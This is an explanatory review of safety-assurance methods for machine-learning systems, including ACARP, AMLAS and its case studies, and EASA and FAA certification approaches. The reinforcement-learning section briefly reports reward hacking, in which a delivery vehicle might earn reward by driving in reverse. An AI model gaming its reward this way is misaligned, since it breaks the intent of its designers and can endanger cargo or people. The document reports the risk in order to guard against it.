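| Audit of labelling tool | 0.1% | £200,000 | 90% | £180 | £30,000 | 167 |

Each campaign that finds nothing lowers the chance of a hidden fault. The chance starts at 10%, and the first campaign would miss one fault in five. The chance that there is a fault and the campaign misses it is therefore 2%, and the chance that there is no fault is 90%. If the campaign finds nothing, the chance that a fault remains is 2 ÷ 92, or about 2.2%. Later campaigns look for rarer problems, such as dense fog at night, so they are less likely to find a fault.

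The team has to reduce an intolerable deficit regardless of cost, though the first campaign's expected gain exceeds its cost in any case. If that campaign goes well, the remaining deficit becomes tolerable and the team can take cost into account. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the second campaign because it costs more than the expected gain. With a disproportion factor of 3, the team would have to run the second campaign but could stop before the third. With a factor of 10, it would have to run the third and a fourth like it, but it still would not have to do the audit.

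The choice of factor makes a difference of two campaigns, or £800,000. The estimates matter as much, because HSE warns that the inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a result which exceeds the limit by less than this is not compelling. The ratio of 3.6 for the third campaign is only just above 3, so it is a weak justification for stopping. The ratio of 167 for the audit leaves much more room for error.

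### Choosing evidence that closes the gap

Developers who decide to film more fog still have to work out which images would help. In 2010 Hawkins and Kelly proposed that developers ask three questions about each item of evidence: whether that type of evidence can support the claim, whether this particular item can, and whether people can trust the item to be what it appears to be.

Each type of evidence has limits. Tests may not trigger every possible output, reviews cannot directly demonstrate that software meets a requirement, and field experience may come from a different environment. Combining types helps only if one covers what another cannot. Another thousand images taken in clear weather would not reduce the fog deficit.

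Evidence of the right type can still be unsuitable. If the team makes its foggy images by digitally adding grey haze to clear ones, the tests may be a poor measure of how the detector performs in real fog. Hawkins and Kelly would let the team address this problem with *backing* evidence, which explains why the main evidence is relevant or trustworthy. Here, that might be a comparison showing that the detector behaves similarly on artificial and real fog.

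To judge trustworthiness, developers also apply the guidewords to the process that produced the evidence. Using "less", they might find that the testers lacked the necessary skill, and using "as well as", that the people who wrote the software also tested it. "Other than" covers a test whose expected result is wrong, so that the software passes without doing what it should. Tests on foggy images are prone to this problem because, if labellers could not see a sign through the fog, they would leave it unlabelled, and the detector's failure to find it would not count as a miss.

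### Separating confidence from safety

Hawkins and colleagues were also concerned that safety cases had become large and rambling. Writers included anything that might bear on safety, so they had no clear reason to stop adding material. The 2011 paper proposed splitting the case into a *safety argument*, which contains only claims about the system and how its developers control each hazard, and a separate *confidence argument*, which gives the reasons for believing the safety argument.

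Developers often draw a safety argument as a diagram of boxes and links. The two arguments join at marked links called *assurance claim points*, which may connect smaller claims to a larger one, a claim to its context, or a claim to its evidence. At each point, developers show that there is good reason to accept the link, that they have looked for deficits in it, and that the remaining deficits are acceptable.

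Hawkins and colleagues describe an assurance deficit as a gap in knowledge that may hide evidence against the claim. For example, if nobody has analysed some code for infinite loops, the developers should ask how likely such an analysis would be to find one. They can accept a deficit if such evidence is unlikely to exist, or if the rest of the argument would support the claim even if it did.

The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical insulin pump. The argument relies on the pump's design document, which was written in an ordinary word processor that could in principle have corrupted it. Hawkins and colleagues accept this deficit because nobody has reported such faults in the word processor, and because tests of the pump would expose an error in the document. The sign detector's labelling tool is a similar case. Hawkins and colleagues also consider whether patients might alter their pumps,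 and rely partly on checks inside the pump that would probably detect tampering and raise an alarm.

Writing a confidence argument for every link could be a huge task, so for large systems Hawkins and colleagues suggest prioritizing the links that matter most for reducing risk. They also advise checking whether separate lines of argument share a deficit. For example, if the team tested both its camera and its map on the same summer drives, neither can make up for the other's lack of winter evidence. Hawkins and colleagues report that in their early experience, separating the confidence argument from the safety argument made arguments clearer and the core safety argument smaller, but they give no measurements.

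### What a customer can ask of its suppliers

A large military project may buy software from dozens of companies, each with its own idea of how much safety assurance is sufficient. *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins and Kelly, 2012), funded by the defence company BAE Systems, sets out rules for this situation. In earlier projects, suppliers had claimed that their software was safe without demonstrating it, or had not understood how it could contribute to hazards in the larger system. The company assembling the system then had to do expensive extra work.

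Under the framework, the customer tells each supplier how its software could contribute to a hazard and how critical that contribution is, on a scale of four levels. Every supplier must address the same five principles, an early version of the "4+1" principles. The required confidence varies with the level:

- At the *critical* level, the supplier must provide "absolute assurance", with no uncertainty that the software meets its safety requirements.
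- At the *high* level, it must have taken "all reasonably practicable steps" to show this.
- At the *medium* level, the remaining uncertainty may lead to a violation only in exceptional circumstances that the supplier has defined.
- At the *low* level, it could lead to a violation, but not one that anybody would expect in normal operation.

The high level is essentially ACARP. The critical level is hard to reconcile with the rest of the York work, because the 2011 paper accepts that developers cannot normally remove every deficit. No supplier could provide "absolute assurance" in the literal sense, so in practice the customer would have to decide how much uncertainty to overlook. The framework was supposed to make that decision explicit.

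The framework also grades how far people can trust each item of evidence. At the critical level, experts produce the evidence and an independent organisation audits the process. At the low level, supervised staff can do the work and check their own compliance with the process. These grades draw on existing standards and bring the York approach much closer to a prescriptive one, but a supplier can still use any method that gives enough confidence in the principles. A supplier that has followed DO-178B or IEC 61508 can use the resulting evidence, but must show how it addresses each principle and plan further work to fill any gaps.

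### Disagreement about impact

The whole method depends on judging how much a deficit matters, and experts can disagree widely about that. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* surveyed five ways of expressing confidence in safety claims and found little evidence that any was fit for purpose. In one of the surveyed studies, twelve experts estimated how often an example system would fail, then revised their estimates after seeing one another's reasoning. Three still had such doubts that they gave a very high failure rate, and the average estimates of the other nine differed by a factor of between 100 and 1,000. When experts disagree this much, one could call a deficit intolerable that another calls broadly acceptable. Attaching probabilities to claims would not remove the problem, because experts would have to supply most of the numbers.

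Defenders of the method can reply that a standards committee also relies on judgement when it decides what each assurance level requires, and often does not record its reasons. A developer who writes "we accept this deficit because the track tests would reveal a large shift" gives a reviewer a specific claim to check. Graydon, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, also reports anecdotal evidence that looking for specific doubts helps people find real problems in safety arguments.

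That reply supports the search for deficits better than it supports the three classes. Graydon suggests testing a different technique by giving two groups of safety experts the same evidence, having only one group use the technique, and seeing which group's members agree more. The same experiment would suit ACARP. Until somebody runs such an experiment, an assessor has little reason to assume that another competent team would have put the same deficits in the same classes, so the classes are best treated as a way of organising a discussion.

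### Room to do too little

A developer estimates both the cost and the benefit of more work, and has a commercial reason to overstate the cost and understate the benefit. The developer also writes the safety case, and tends to favour evidence that supports it. Evidence about systems that are hard to analyse, such as neural networks, can also be expensive, so a rule based only on cost would let developers know less about these systems than they would have to know about simpler software.

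The intolerable class is the main protection against this. If the team cannot afford enough evidence about fog, it has to change the car or keep it out of fog. The safeguards around ALARP would also help if assessors applied them to ACARP. The developer would have to prove that the cost was disproportionate, and could not use its own lack of money as a justification. But ALARP also relies on recognised good practice to set a minimum, and machine learning has much less of it.

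Developers can also avoid work by considering each deficit alone. In real cases from several industries, Menon and colleagues found a common argument that a system's risk was ALARP because the risk from each hazard was. This argument fails because developers may have missed a hazard, a measure against one hazard may make another worse, and an operator relied on to guard against several hazards may face them all at once. A measure can also cost too much to justify for any single hazard but be justified for all of them together. The same is true of deficits. A winter of filming might be out of proportion for fog alone, but not if the same drives also provide images of snow and low sun. An assessor should therefore ask for the cost of dealing with related deficits together, and for the effect of leaving all of them in place.

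### Deficits that nobody has found

Developers can weigh only the deficits they know about. Graydon makes this point about methods that measure confidence by counting the doubts developers have removed. Removing three of four doubts is meaningful only if there are no other important ones. ACARP also gives teams an incentive to search less carefully, because they then find fewer deficits and have less to justify.

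The confidence argument partly addresses this by requiring developers to justify how they searched. An assessor can ask who took part, whether they applied every guideword at every step, and what experience they had of similar systems failing. Even a good search has limits, as the Boeing 777 incident shows. The guideword "less" might have led someone to ask whether the list of accelerometer failures was complete, but that person would still have had to think of a failure followed by a restart and a second failure. The rule for risk has a similar limit, because HSE expects employers to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm.

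A list of objectives can fill some of these gaps by recording what other teams have learned, for example that ice on the lens looks different from mist in the air.

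## The AMLAS method for machine-learning components

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the leading justification-based method for learned components, passes on this kind of experience, but its users decide how much work to do. Researchers at the University of York published the first version in February 2021, according to the university's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021). The method has six stages, each with an argument pattern. Developers who fill in all six patterns with facts about their own system have a safety case for the component.

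Hawkins and colleagues wrote that first version mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, such as the sign detector. Paterson and colleagues revised the method in their 2025 journal paper, which uses the detector as its worked example. Generative AI, such as large language models, is largely outside the method's scope.

### The six stages

The patterns are diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety arguments. In the table, which follows the 2021 version, G marks a claim, A marks an assumption, and J marks a justification, or written reason for accepting one of the developers' choices.

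| Stage | What the developers must justify | Where it sits in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements given to the component are right for this system and setting | A1.1, an assumption beside the top claim, which the safety case for the whole system has to support |
| 2. Safety requirements | How they translated those requirements into measurable properties of a model, and how they checked the translation | J2.1, beside the step from one set of requirements to the other; J2.2, beside the claim that the translation is valid |
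| 3. Data | Data of the specified kind can produce an adequate model, and the specification covers the right properties | A report that supports claim G3.2; J3.1, beside the step that takes each property in turn |
| 4. Learning | The developers' own test results are good enough, and they chose a suitable type of model, settings and process | J4.1, beside the claim about test results; a development log that supports claims G4.5 to G4.7 |
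| 5. Verification | The mix of testing and mathematical proof, and the match between what they proved and what safety requires | J5.1, beside the choice of methods; J5.2, beside the claim about proof |
| 6. Deployment | The test scenarios represent real use, and the list of expected errors is adequate | J6.1, beside the claim about integration; J6.2, beside the claim about the system's design |

If verification fails, developers may have to collect more images or rewrite a requirement, so they may need to repeat the stages several times.

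The rest of the argument depends on the assumption in stage 1. If safety engineers give the detector the wrong requirements, careful work in the other five stages will not correct them. Hawkins and colleagues leave this problem to the safety case for the whole system. They also expect domain experts or regulators to supply the targets for acceptable risk. According to the Lloyd's Register Foundation, York's companion guidance for whole systems, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), has eight stages and sits above AMLAS.

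The data and learning arguments are confidence arguments, so they join the main argument at assurance claim points. Well-chosen images are a reason to trust a model that learned from them, but they do not make a car safe by themselves.

Paterson and colleagues redesigned the deployment stage in 2025. Developers now record their assumptions about the hardware, software and surroundings, check the real platform against them, and argue that monitoring will reveal any later departures from them. For example, the car's computer may need a lighter software library that stores the detector's weights less precisely. The team would then repeat its verification tests on that computer to check whether the detector still meets its safety requirements.

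### Turning safety requirements into a score

Besides meeting the 95% detection requirement and the 1% limit on false reports, the detector must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. In stage 2, Paterson and colleagues replace all three requirements with a single score, a *mean average precision* of at least 0.90. This common measure combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct, and how well its boxes fit. The detector must reach 0.90 across the expected range of rain, fog, glare, lighting, damage and obstruction.

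The translation needs a careful justification at J2.1, because a detector could reach the score and still be unsafe. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs without any false alarms, and never finds the other 10%, has an average precision of 0.90 for stop signs but fails the 95% requirement. Paterson and colleagues require the team to show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements. To do so, the team would probably have to raise the threshold or keep the detection rate as a separate requirement. The 2021 guidance warned that one measure is rarely enough and that errors differ in importance. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than reading it as 70 mph.

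### Whether the images are sufficient

In stage 3, developers set requirements for the relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness of their data. The table gives example requirements for the sign detector and the responses that Paterson and colleagues imagine.

| Property | Requirement | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The images represent what the car's own camera will see | A different camera took them, but it performs comparably and has the same resolution |
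| Relevance | Every sign is one found on UK roads | Staff remove the signs that occur only in Germany |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Labellers received training, and somebody checked a random sample of their boxes |
| Balance | Each sign in the highway code appears equally often | The team merged the rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs |
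| Completeness | The images cover every viable combination of the listed conditions | Too few showed heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones |

A reviewer can test each of these responses. The word "comparably" needs to be supported by measurements of both cameras. Merging the wildlife warnings is harmless only if the car should respond to all of them the same way. Synthetic rain needs the same kind of evidence as artificial fog. A reviewer can also question the balance requirement, since equal numbers may not be the safest choice when a missed stop sign can do far more harm than a missed parking sign.

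Completeness is the hardest to achieve. The listed conditions include four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. Some cannot occur, but if all could, and each needed the same 59 faultless results as fog, the team would have to collect about 102,000 independent images of stop signs alone.

Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example with 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which make 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They accept that most practical systems will have such gaps, but developers have to identify the gaps and explain why they do not undermine the case. One acceptable reason might be that the detector does equally well on 30 mph and 50 mph signs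 in the same conditions. The guidance does not set a maximum number of gaps.

Two medical examples in the 2021 guidance show why a large data set may not be enough. A model for detecting acute kidney failure had excellent reported accuracy, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male. In a study of eye disease, a model made 30% fewer errors after researchers replaced three specialists' majority-vote labels with labels the specialists had agreed on through discussion. More data would not have corrected either problem if it came from the same patients or the same labelling process.

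### Testing and proof in fog

Verification uses a separate set of images that the developers must not see. If they knew which images the detector failed on, they could train it to handle those images without fixing the wider weakness. The set need not be balanced or complete. The people who assemble it look for realistic ways to make the detector fail. They include many images at the extremes of the expected conditions, as well as combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where they cannot get real photographs, they alter existing ones.

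Fog is particularly difficult for this car's sensors, so Paterson and colleagues also use a mathematical tool called DeepCert. They first model fog with an adjustable density, where zero is a clear picture. For a given photograph, DeepCert can then prove that the network's label stays correct at every density up to some limit ε, whereas ordinary testing would check only the densities tried.

Testing and proof compensate for each other's weaknesses, which a team can explain in J5.1. Tests can use real photographs that capture the variety of real fog, but they cover only those photographs. The proof covers a continuous range of fog densities, but only for the pictures in the verification set and only for fog that behaves like the model of fog. Proof also still takes too much computation for many of the large networks that industry uses, and verifying the positions of the boxes requires a different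 technique from verifying the labels. The pattern allows a team to use only one method if it can justify the choice.

The resulting graph is illustrative, not measured from a real detector. The score falls as the fog thickens and drops below the required 0.90 once the density exceeds 0.5. Paterson and colleagues conclude that the team can argue the detector is robust if the fog never exceeds that density in normal operation.

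The figure of 0.5 means little until it is related to how far a driver can see. If it corresponded to a visibility of 300 metres, the detector would fail in fog that motorists meet every winter, whereas at 50 metres it would fail only in fog that would keep many people at home. Hawkins and colleagues had made the same point about rain: a user who knows how far each pixel can change before a network fails still knows little about how well it will work in the rain. The conversion to visibility belongs in J5.2. The team also stated that the detector should be at least as capable in fog as a highly competent human driver, which the graph cannot show without measurements of human drivers in the same fog.

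### A list of questions without a pass mark

AMLAS has many fixed requirements. The 2021 guidance contains 17 activities and uses the word "shall" for whatever is compulsory. Developers must set requirements for both performance and robustness, carry out at least one verification activity for every safety requirement, and keep three separate data sets. They produce or use 34 items, from a description of the operating environment to a log of erroneous behaviour. In this sense AMLAS is a list, and one of the main advantages of a list is that a manager short of money cannot quietly drop a required step such as independent verification.

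DO-178C's coverage objective is met once a tester has measured that every statement has run. But an AMLAS team can write all 34 items and still not have done enough, because somebody also has to find the reasons in them convincing. AMLAS sets no detection rate, number of images or density of fog, and it has no assurance levels. A note advises that verification should be more independent for more critical models, but each team decides how much more independent.

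AMLAS therefore prescribes which questions developers must answer but leaves them to justify that their answers are good enough. That suits a field with little settled practice, but a weak reviewer could treat 34 completed documents as a pass, and two competent reviewers could disagree about the same documents. AMLAS has no equivalent of ACARP for deciding when a remaining assurance deficit is small enough, so a team would have to supply such a rule itself.

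### What medical developers found

In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2022), Laher, Brackstone and colleagues compared AMLAS with existing practice at two healthcare manufacturers. One made a system to help radiologists find breast cancer on mammograms, and the other made a system to identify patients likely to need unplanned care. Both manufacturers judged safety mostly by performance scores. The second, for example, required a score above 0.80 on a common measure of how well a model separates two groups. The first said it was difficult to separate better performance from better safety.

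Laher and colleagues objected that a good overall score may hide poor results for some kinds of patient, and that neither company had explicitly derived its scores from the hazards of the wider care system. Neither had set safety requirements for its data under the four AMLAS headings. The second company also warned that extra data for independent verification might be hard to obtain. The reviewers concluded that AMLAS was suitable for healthcare if manufacturers had additional guidance. But their evidence came from workshops rather than a full trial, and the authors included staff of both companies and one of the creators of AMLAS.

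NHS Digital then provided the additional guidance in *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023. Manufacturers must explain why they chose a particular measure, such as the balance between missed cases and false alarms, and consider whether the data include enough patients with rare conditions. They must also consider bias and set a requirement for what happens when live patients start to differ from those in the training data. NHS Digital made the questions more specific but still left manufacturers and clinicians to set the thresholds.

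In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues applied AMLAS principles to the AI Clinician, an experimental system for treating sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. The system recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The team defined four unsafe decisions, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with low blood pressure. Doctors have no clear, agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so the team repeated its analysis over a range of values.

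They then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, a value they found by trial and error. In 984,269 recorded decision points, clinicians had made one of the unsafe decisions 21,489 times. The original system would have recommended one 20,079 times and the retrained system 18,929 times, 12% less often than the clinicians.

That is an improvement, but 18,929 may still be too many. The comparison with clinicians is also uncertain. They had left low blood pressure largely untreated in 54% of the relevant cases, but Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some of these patients were probably near the end of life and that doctors may have had good reasons in other cases. If so, the clinicians were safer than the records suggest, and the system compares less well with them. The project did not cover the data and deployment stages, and the team described its approach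 as necessary but not sufficient.

### Emergency braking and wildfire alerts

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, a system that brakes when a pedestrian is in a car's path. They believed it was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators. The safety case was large even though SMIRK runs only in a simulator and they limited it to simple conditions on rural roads.

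The safety case for SMIRK identifies two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the result could well be fatal, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, the result may also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to intervene. The requirements therefore allow SMIRK to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but allow false detections in no more than 0.1% of images.

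They also required 93% accuracy within 80 metres, a figure they took from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then validated empirically. The guidance offers its examples only as clarification, but when a method has no pass mark of its own, an illustrative number can easily become the starting point for a real requirement.

Another requirement is that in 99% of five-frame sequences, SMIRK must miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame. This is stricter than it looks. A detector that missed 7% of frames at random would fail, because it would miss two or more frames in about 4% of sequences. Detectors also tend to miss the same person in successive frames, which would raise that percentage. A team that checked only SMIRK's error rate per frame could therefore stop before the system met this requirement.

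Borg and colleagues drew three main lessons. Simulated images were a particularly limited source of things that the system should not mistake for a pedestrian. People needed training to interpret object detectors' scores. The formula for choosing the best model involved important trade-offs between errors, so the whole team had to agree on it. All three lessons concern judgements that an assessor could easily overlook in a finished safety case.

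Paterson and colleagues report that the developers of a wildfire-alert system for satellites followed all six stages. The system's safety case centres on two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one, and traces how the developers controlled each from stage to stage. This lets a reviewer see which evidence supports each part of the claim. But the mission was simulated, as an engineer at the satellite company Craft Prospect explains on the University of York's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page. The case therefore shows that a team can complete the argument, but not whether the evidence the team judged "sufficient" would be sufficient in orbit.

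### Reinforcement learning

The AI Clinician uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns which actions earn the most reward. AMLAS fits this less well, because such a system often generates its own data by acting in a simulator. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the method's three data sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. Developers have to justify the plans under the same four headings. For instance, a simulator must reproduce the real dynamics accurately, and training must put the system in enough different situations.

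The example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal before running out of energy on at least 60% of missions, collide with an obstacle on at most 10%, and spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones. A separate verification team ran 500 missions from random positions and 250 starting near the obstacle.

| Result | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | 60.8% | 57.6% |
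| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Collided | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues judged that the vehicle met its requirements in the random tests but failed two of the three near the obstacle, and they advised revising the plans. A team that had run only the random tests would have moved on to deployment.

The random tests were also weaker evidence than this verdict suggests. With 500 missions, a result of 60.8% is compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to 65%, so the vehicle may not meet the 60% requirement. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, and an average of 15.5 steps could include many missions with well over 20. AMLAS has a place for developers to explain why their results are good enough, but they have to notice such problems themselves.

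Imrie and colleagues also warn about *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward by behaving in an unwanted way. Their vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous for its cargo. Verification therefore needs measures other than the reward. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot, and they will then also have to show that evidence from a simulator applies to the real world.

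### Open questions about metrics, data and monitoring

Paterson and colleagues say that published studies provide some evidence that people can apply AMLAS in various sectors. They are still evaluating how well it produces a clear safety case, and they leave three main questions open.

The first is how to define precise metrics for safety requirements. It is hard to connect a measure convenient for engineers with the harm people want to avoid, as the manufacturers in the NHS review and the sign detector's score of 0.90 both show.

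They also ask how to justify the desired properties of data in terms of safety. They took relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness from a survey of machine-learning research, so these reflect general good practice rather than an analysis of what causes accidents. A team can show that its images are balanced without knowing how much an imbalance would increase the risk.

The remaining question is how to monitor a system so that its requirements and evidence stay valid throughout its life. Some changes are easy to detect. For example, a car can measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark for the detector. Others appear only when people use the system. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that is now in clinical trials and clinical use. Its developers had to reopen their hazard analysis after deployment because they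 had not foreseen that the system could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on the image. This error would not lower a score that counted only correct diagnoses.

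## Aviation's objectives for machine learning and how they scale with risk

Unlike AMLAS, aviation guidance has assurance levels, and European regulators have kept them for machine learning. In March 2024 EASA published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which lists about 130 objectives. How many of them a developer must meet, and how strictly, depends on how much harm a failure could do and how much authority the system has. EASA warns that the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. But EASA can already apply the objectives to individual projects through special conditions and certification review items, which set terms for approving designs that existing rules do not cover.

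### Harm and authority as separate scales

Engineers set the assurance level of a learned component as they would for any other aircraft software. EASA adds an *AI level*, which describes how the system and its users divide the work. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| AI level | Role of the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Augments what a person can do | Outlining the runway in a camera image |
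| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Suggesting a cruising altitude |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person | Taxiing along a route the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | Collaborates with a person | Working out with the pilot how to handle an engine problem |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | Flying a cargo aircraft that somebody on the ground monitors |
| 3B | Decides and acts unsupervised | Flying a cargo aircraft that nobody monitors |

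At Level 1, a person makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, but the user can override them at any time and remains accountable. At Level 3, the system has full authority. Issue 2 sets objectives only for Levels 1 and 2.

EASA treats a system's authority and the harm it could cause as largely independent scales. A system that only outlines the runway is at Level 1A, but if a pilot relies on it to land in fog, a wrong outline could be catastrophic. A Level 2 system that retunes the radio has more authority but might do far less harm.

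### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Existing standards rely on *development assurance*, in which developers trace each piece of a system back to a requirement. EASA extends this with *learning assurance*, a set of planned activities meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance. It must also generalise to data not used in training and be robust in adverse conditions.

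Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Going down the left side, they break the system's requirements into smaller ones until they can write code. Going up the right side, they test each layer against the requirements opposite it. Learning assurance adds a second V, which turns the drawing into a W. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The developers define the conditions in which the component has to work, known as its *operational design domain*, and write requirements for the component and its data.
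2. They collect and label data, then divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose a type of model, train it, and measure its performance, stability and robustness.
4. They convert the trained model into software or hardware that can run on the aircraft, and check that the conversion has not harmed it.
5. They test the converted model and verify the whole component against its requirements.

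The first three steps form one V and the last two form the other. The join between them needs its own evidence because a converted network may perform differently from the trained one, as the sign detector might on its car's computer. Objective LM-09 therefore calls for a performance test of the trained model, and IMP-08 for another test of the converted model on the test data. DO-178C still governs the ordinary code that runs the network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody can check the converted model's fidelity by examining individual items of software or hardware, so developers have to assess it after integration.

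### How the two scales set the amount of work

EASA groups its objectives into four blocks. The counts below treat the versions for supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (from unlabelled ones) as separate objectives.

| Block | Objectives | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness analysis | 21 | Intended use, safety, security and ethics |
| AI assurance | 63 | Data, training, verification, conversion and explanations for engineers |
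| Human factors | 44 | Explanations for users, teamwork, and handling of errors and failures |
| Safety risk mitigation | 2 | Extra protection if the other work leaves too much risk |

Every applicant must complete the full trustworthiness analysis. Beyond that, EASA uses the assurance level to give each objective one of three grades: the applicant should satisfy it with independence, should satisfy it, or may choose whether to satisfy it. A separate mark shows the lowest AI level at which the objective applies.

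Objective LM-13, for example, concerns the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions. If the grade leaves this objective to the applicant's discretion, the developers of a runway detector could skip tests in glare. If they should satisfy it, they have to run and document these tests. If they should satisfy it with independence, someone else must also check the work. A stricter grade can add a task or a second person, but it does not set how many glare images the developers need or what score the detector must reach.

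A higher AI level mainly adds new subjects to examine. When operating procedures require a system's decision to be validated, HF-04 requires the system to be able to ask the user for a cross-check. This does not arise at Level 1, where the user makes every decision. HF-07 requires a system to detect poor decisions by its user when time is short, and to alert and help the user, which makes sense for an automated teammate but is unnecessary for a system that only outlines a runway.

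One objective on the list, SRM-01, requires the applicant to determine whether it has covered the learning assurance and explainability objectives sufficiently, or whether the aircraft needs another layer of protection to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. For the runway detector, that layer might be an independent check against satellite navigation. EASA includes this step because developers may not always be able to understand a learned model's inner workings well enough to satisfy all the other objectives.

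### A ceiling on criticality

EASA will initially reject aircraft applications in which the learned component includes anything at Levels A or B, which cover the most dangerous functions, regardless of how much evidence the applicant provides. Operating experience is limited, and there are no accepted methods yet for meeting some of the hardest objectives. Unsupervised learning is limited to Level D or below. EASA says this is partly because methods are still immature for LM-04, which requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds", or numerical limits on how much worse a model will do on new data.

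This resembles the York class of intolerable deficits, except that EASA sets the limit for a whole category of systems. The limit also varies between parts of aviation. EASA's table puts aircraft Level C in the same column as the second-highest software level for air traffic management, but EASA will accept learned components at Level C and not at the air traffic management level.

Designers of conventional systems can sometimes assign a component a lower assurance level because an independent component backs it up. EASA does not allow this reduction inside a learned component. Otherwise a designer could put a neural network in a Level A function, add a backup, assign the network Level C and so avoid the ceiling. The drawback is that a good backup cannot lower the network's level, even where it makes the aircraft much safer.

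### From concept paper to regulation

On 10 November 2025 EASA published a draft rule for public comment, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA says the draft proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) quotes the agency as wanting to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

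In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that its proposal still classifies systems by their authority and also adjusts the assurance requirements according to their effect on safety. The proposal keeps an initial limit on criticality and rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems. Models must learn offline, and developers must control and document each update. This makes it much easier to decide when assurance is sufficient, because test results apply to one fixed set of weights and would soon be out of date if the weights changed on every flight.

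The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that the rules should not grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings, and that systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track are unsuitable there. EASA's scheme would allow some of that authority at Level 2 but require more evidence about teamwork and oversight. The two therefore disagree about whether extra assurance can justify letting AI make any of these decisions.

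A second proposal is supposed to connect the general framework to the existing rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled consultation on it for the first quarter of 2026 and final decisions for 2027. The consultation did not happen on time. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* page shows that its first proposal of any kind that year, on 28 April, concerned aerodromes. In September, NPA 2025-07 was still the only proposed rule on the list of recent AI work that EASA gave to a conference of aviation authorities.

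In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and asked for comments by 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. According to the essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), it would also let an applicant reduce a system's assurance level by one if it demonstrated a net safety benefit, though not for the most catastrophic failures or below a set minimum. That would be a considerable change, since assurance levels have so far been based on the harm a system could do, without counting the accidents it might prevent. It could also be hard to apply, because an applicant would need good evidence of the benefit to justify producing less evidence about the system.

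In a conference paper, EASA (2026) says that, as a general rule, assurance effort should match both the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". The paper applies this rule to AI tools that approved organisations use in their work. An organisation may not need to qualify a tool if people fully and independently verify everything it produces. If the organisation relies on the tool's output in a safety-related activity without such checks, it should qualify the tool to a level that reflects the risk. An AI system that looks for cracks in X-ray images could therefore need very different amounts of assurance at two maintenance companies, depending on whether an inspector also examines every image.

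### The American route, one application at a time

The FAA has started from individual products instead of a general list. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, call Europe's approach "top-down" and America's "bottom-up". The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety keeps existing certification methods wherever they are adequate. When a project needs something new, the applicant and the FAA negotiate it in an *issue paper*, which records how the applicant will show compliance.

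Collins used this route for a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. It is at Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins submitted a paper describing the network, its intended operating conditions, the training data and how the company had collected them, and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations, and the FAA approved the issue paper.

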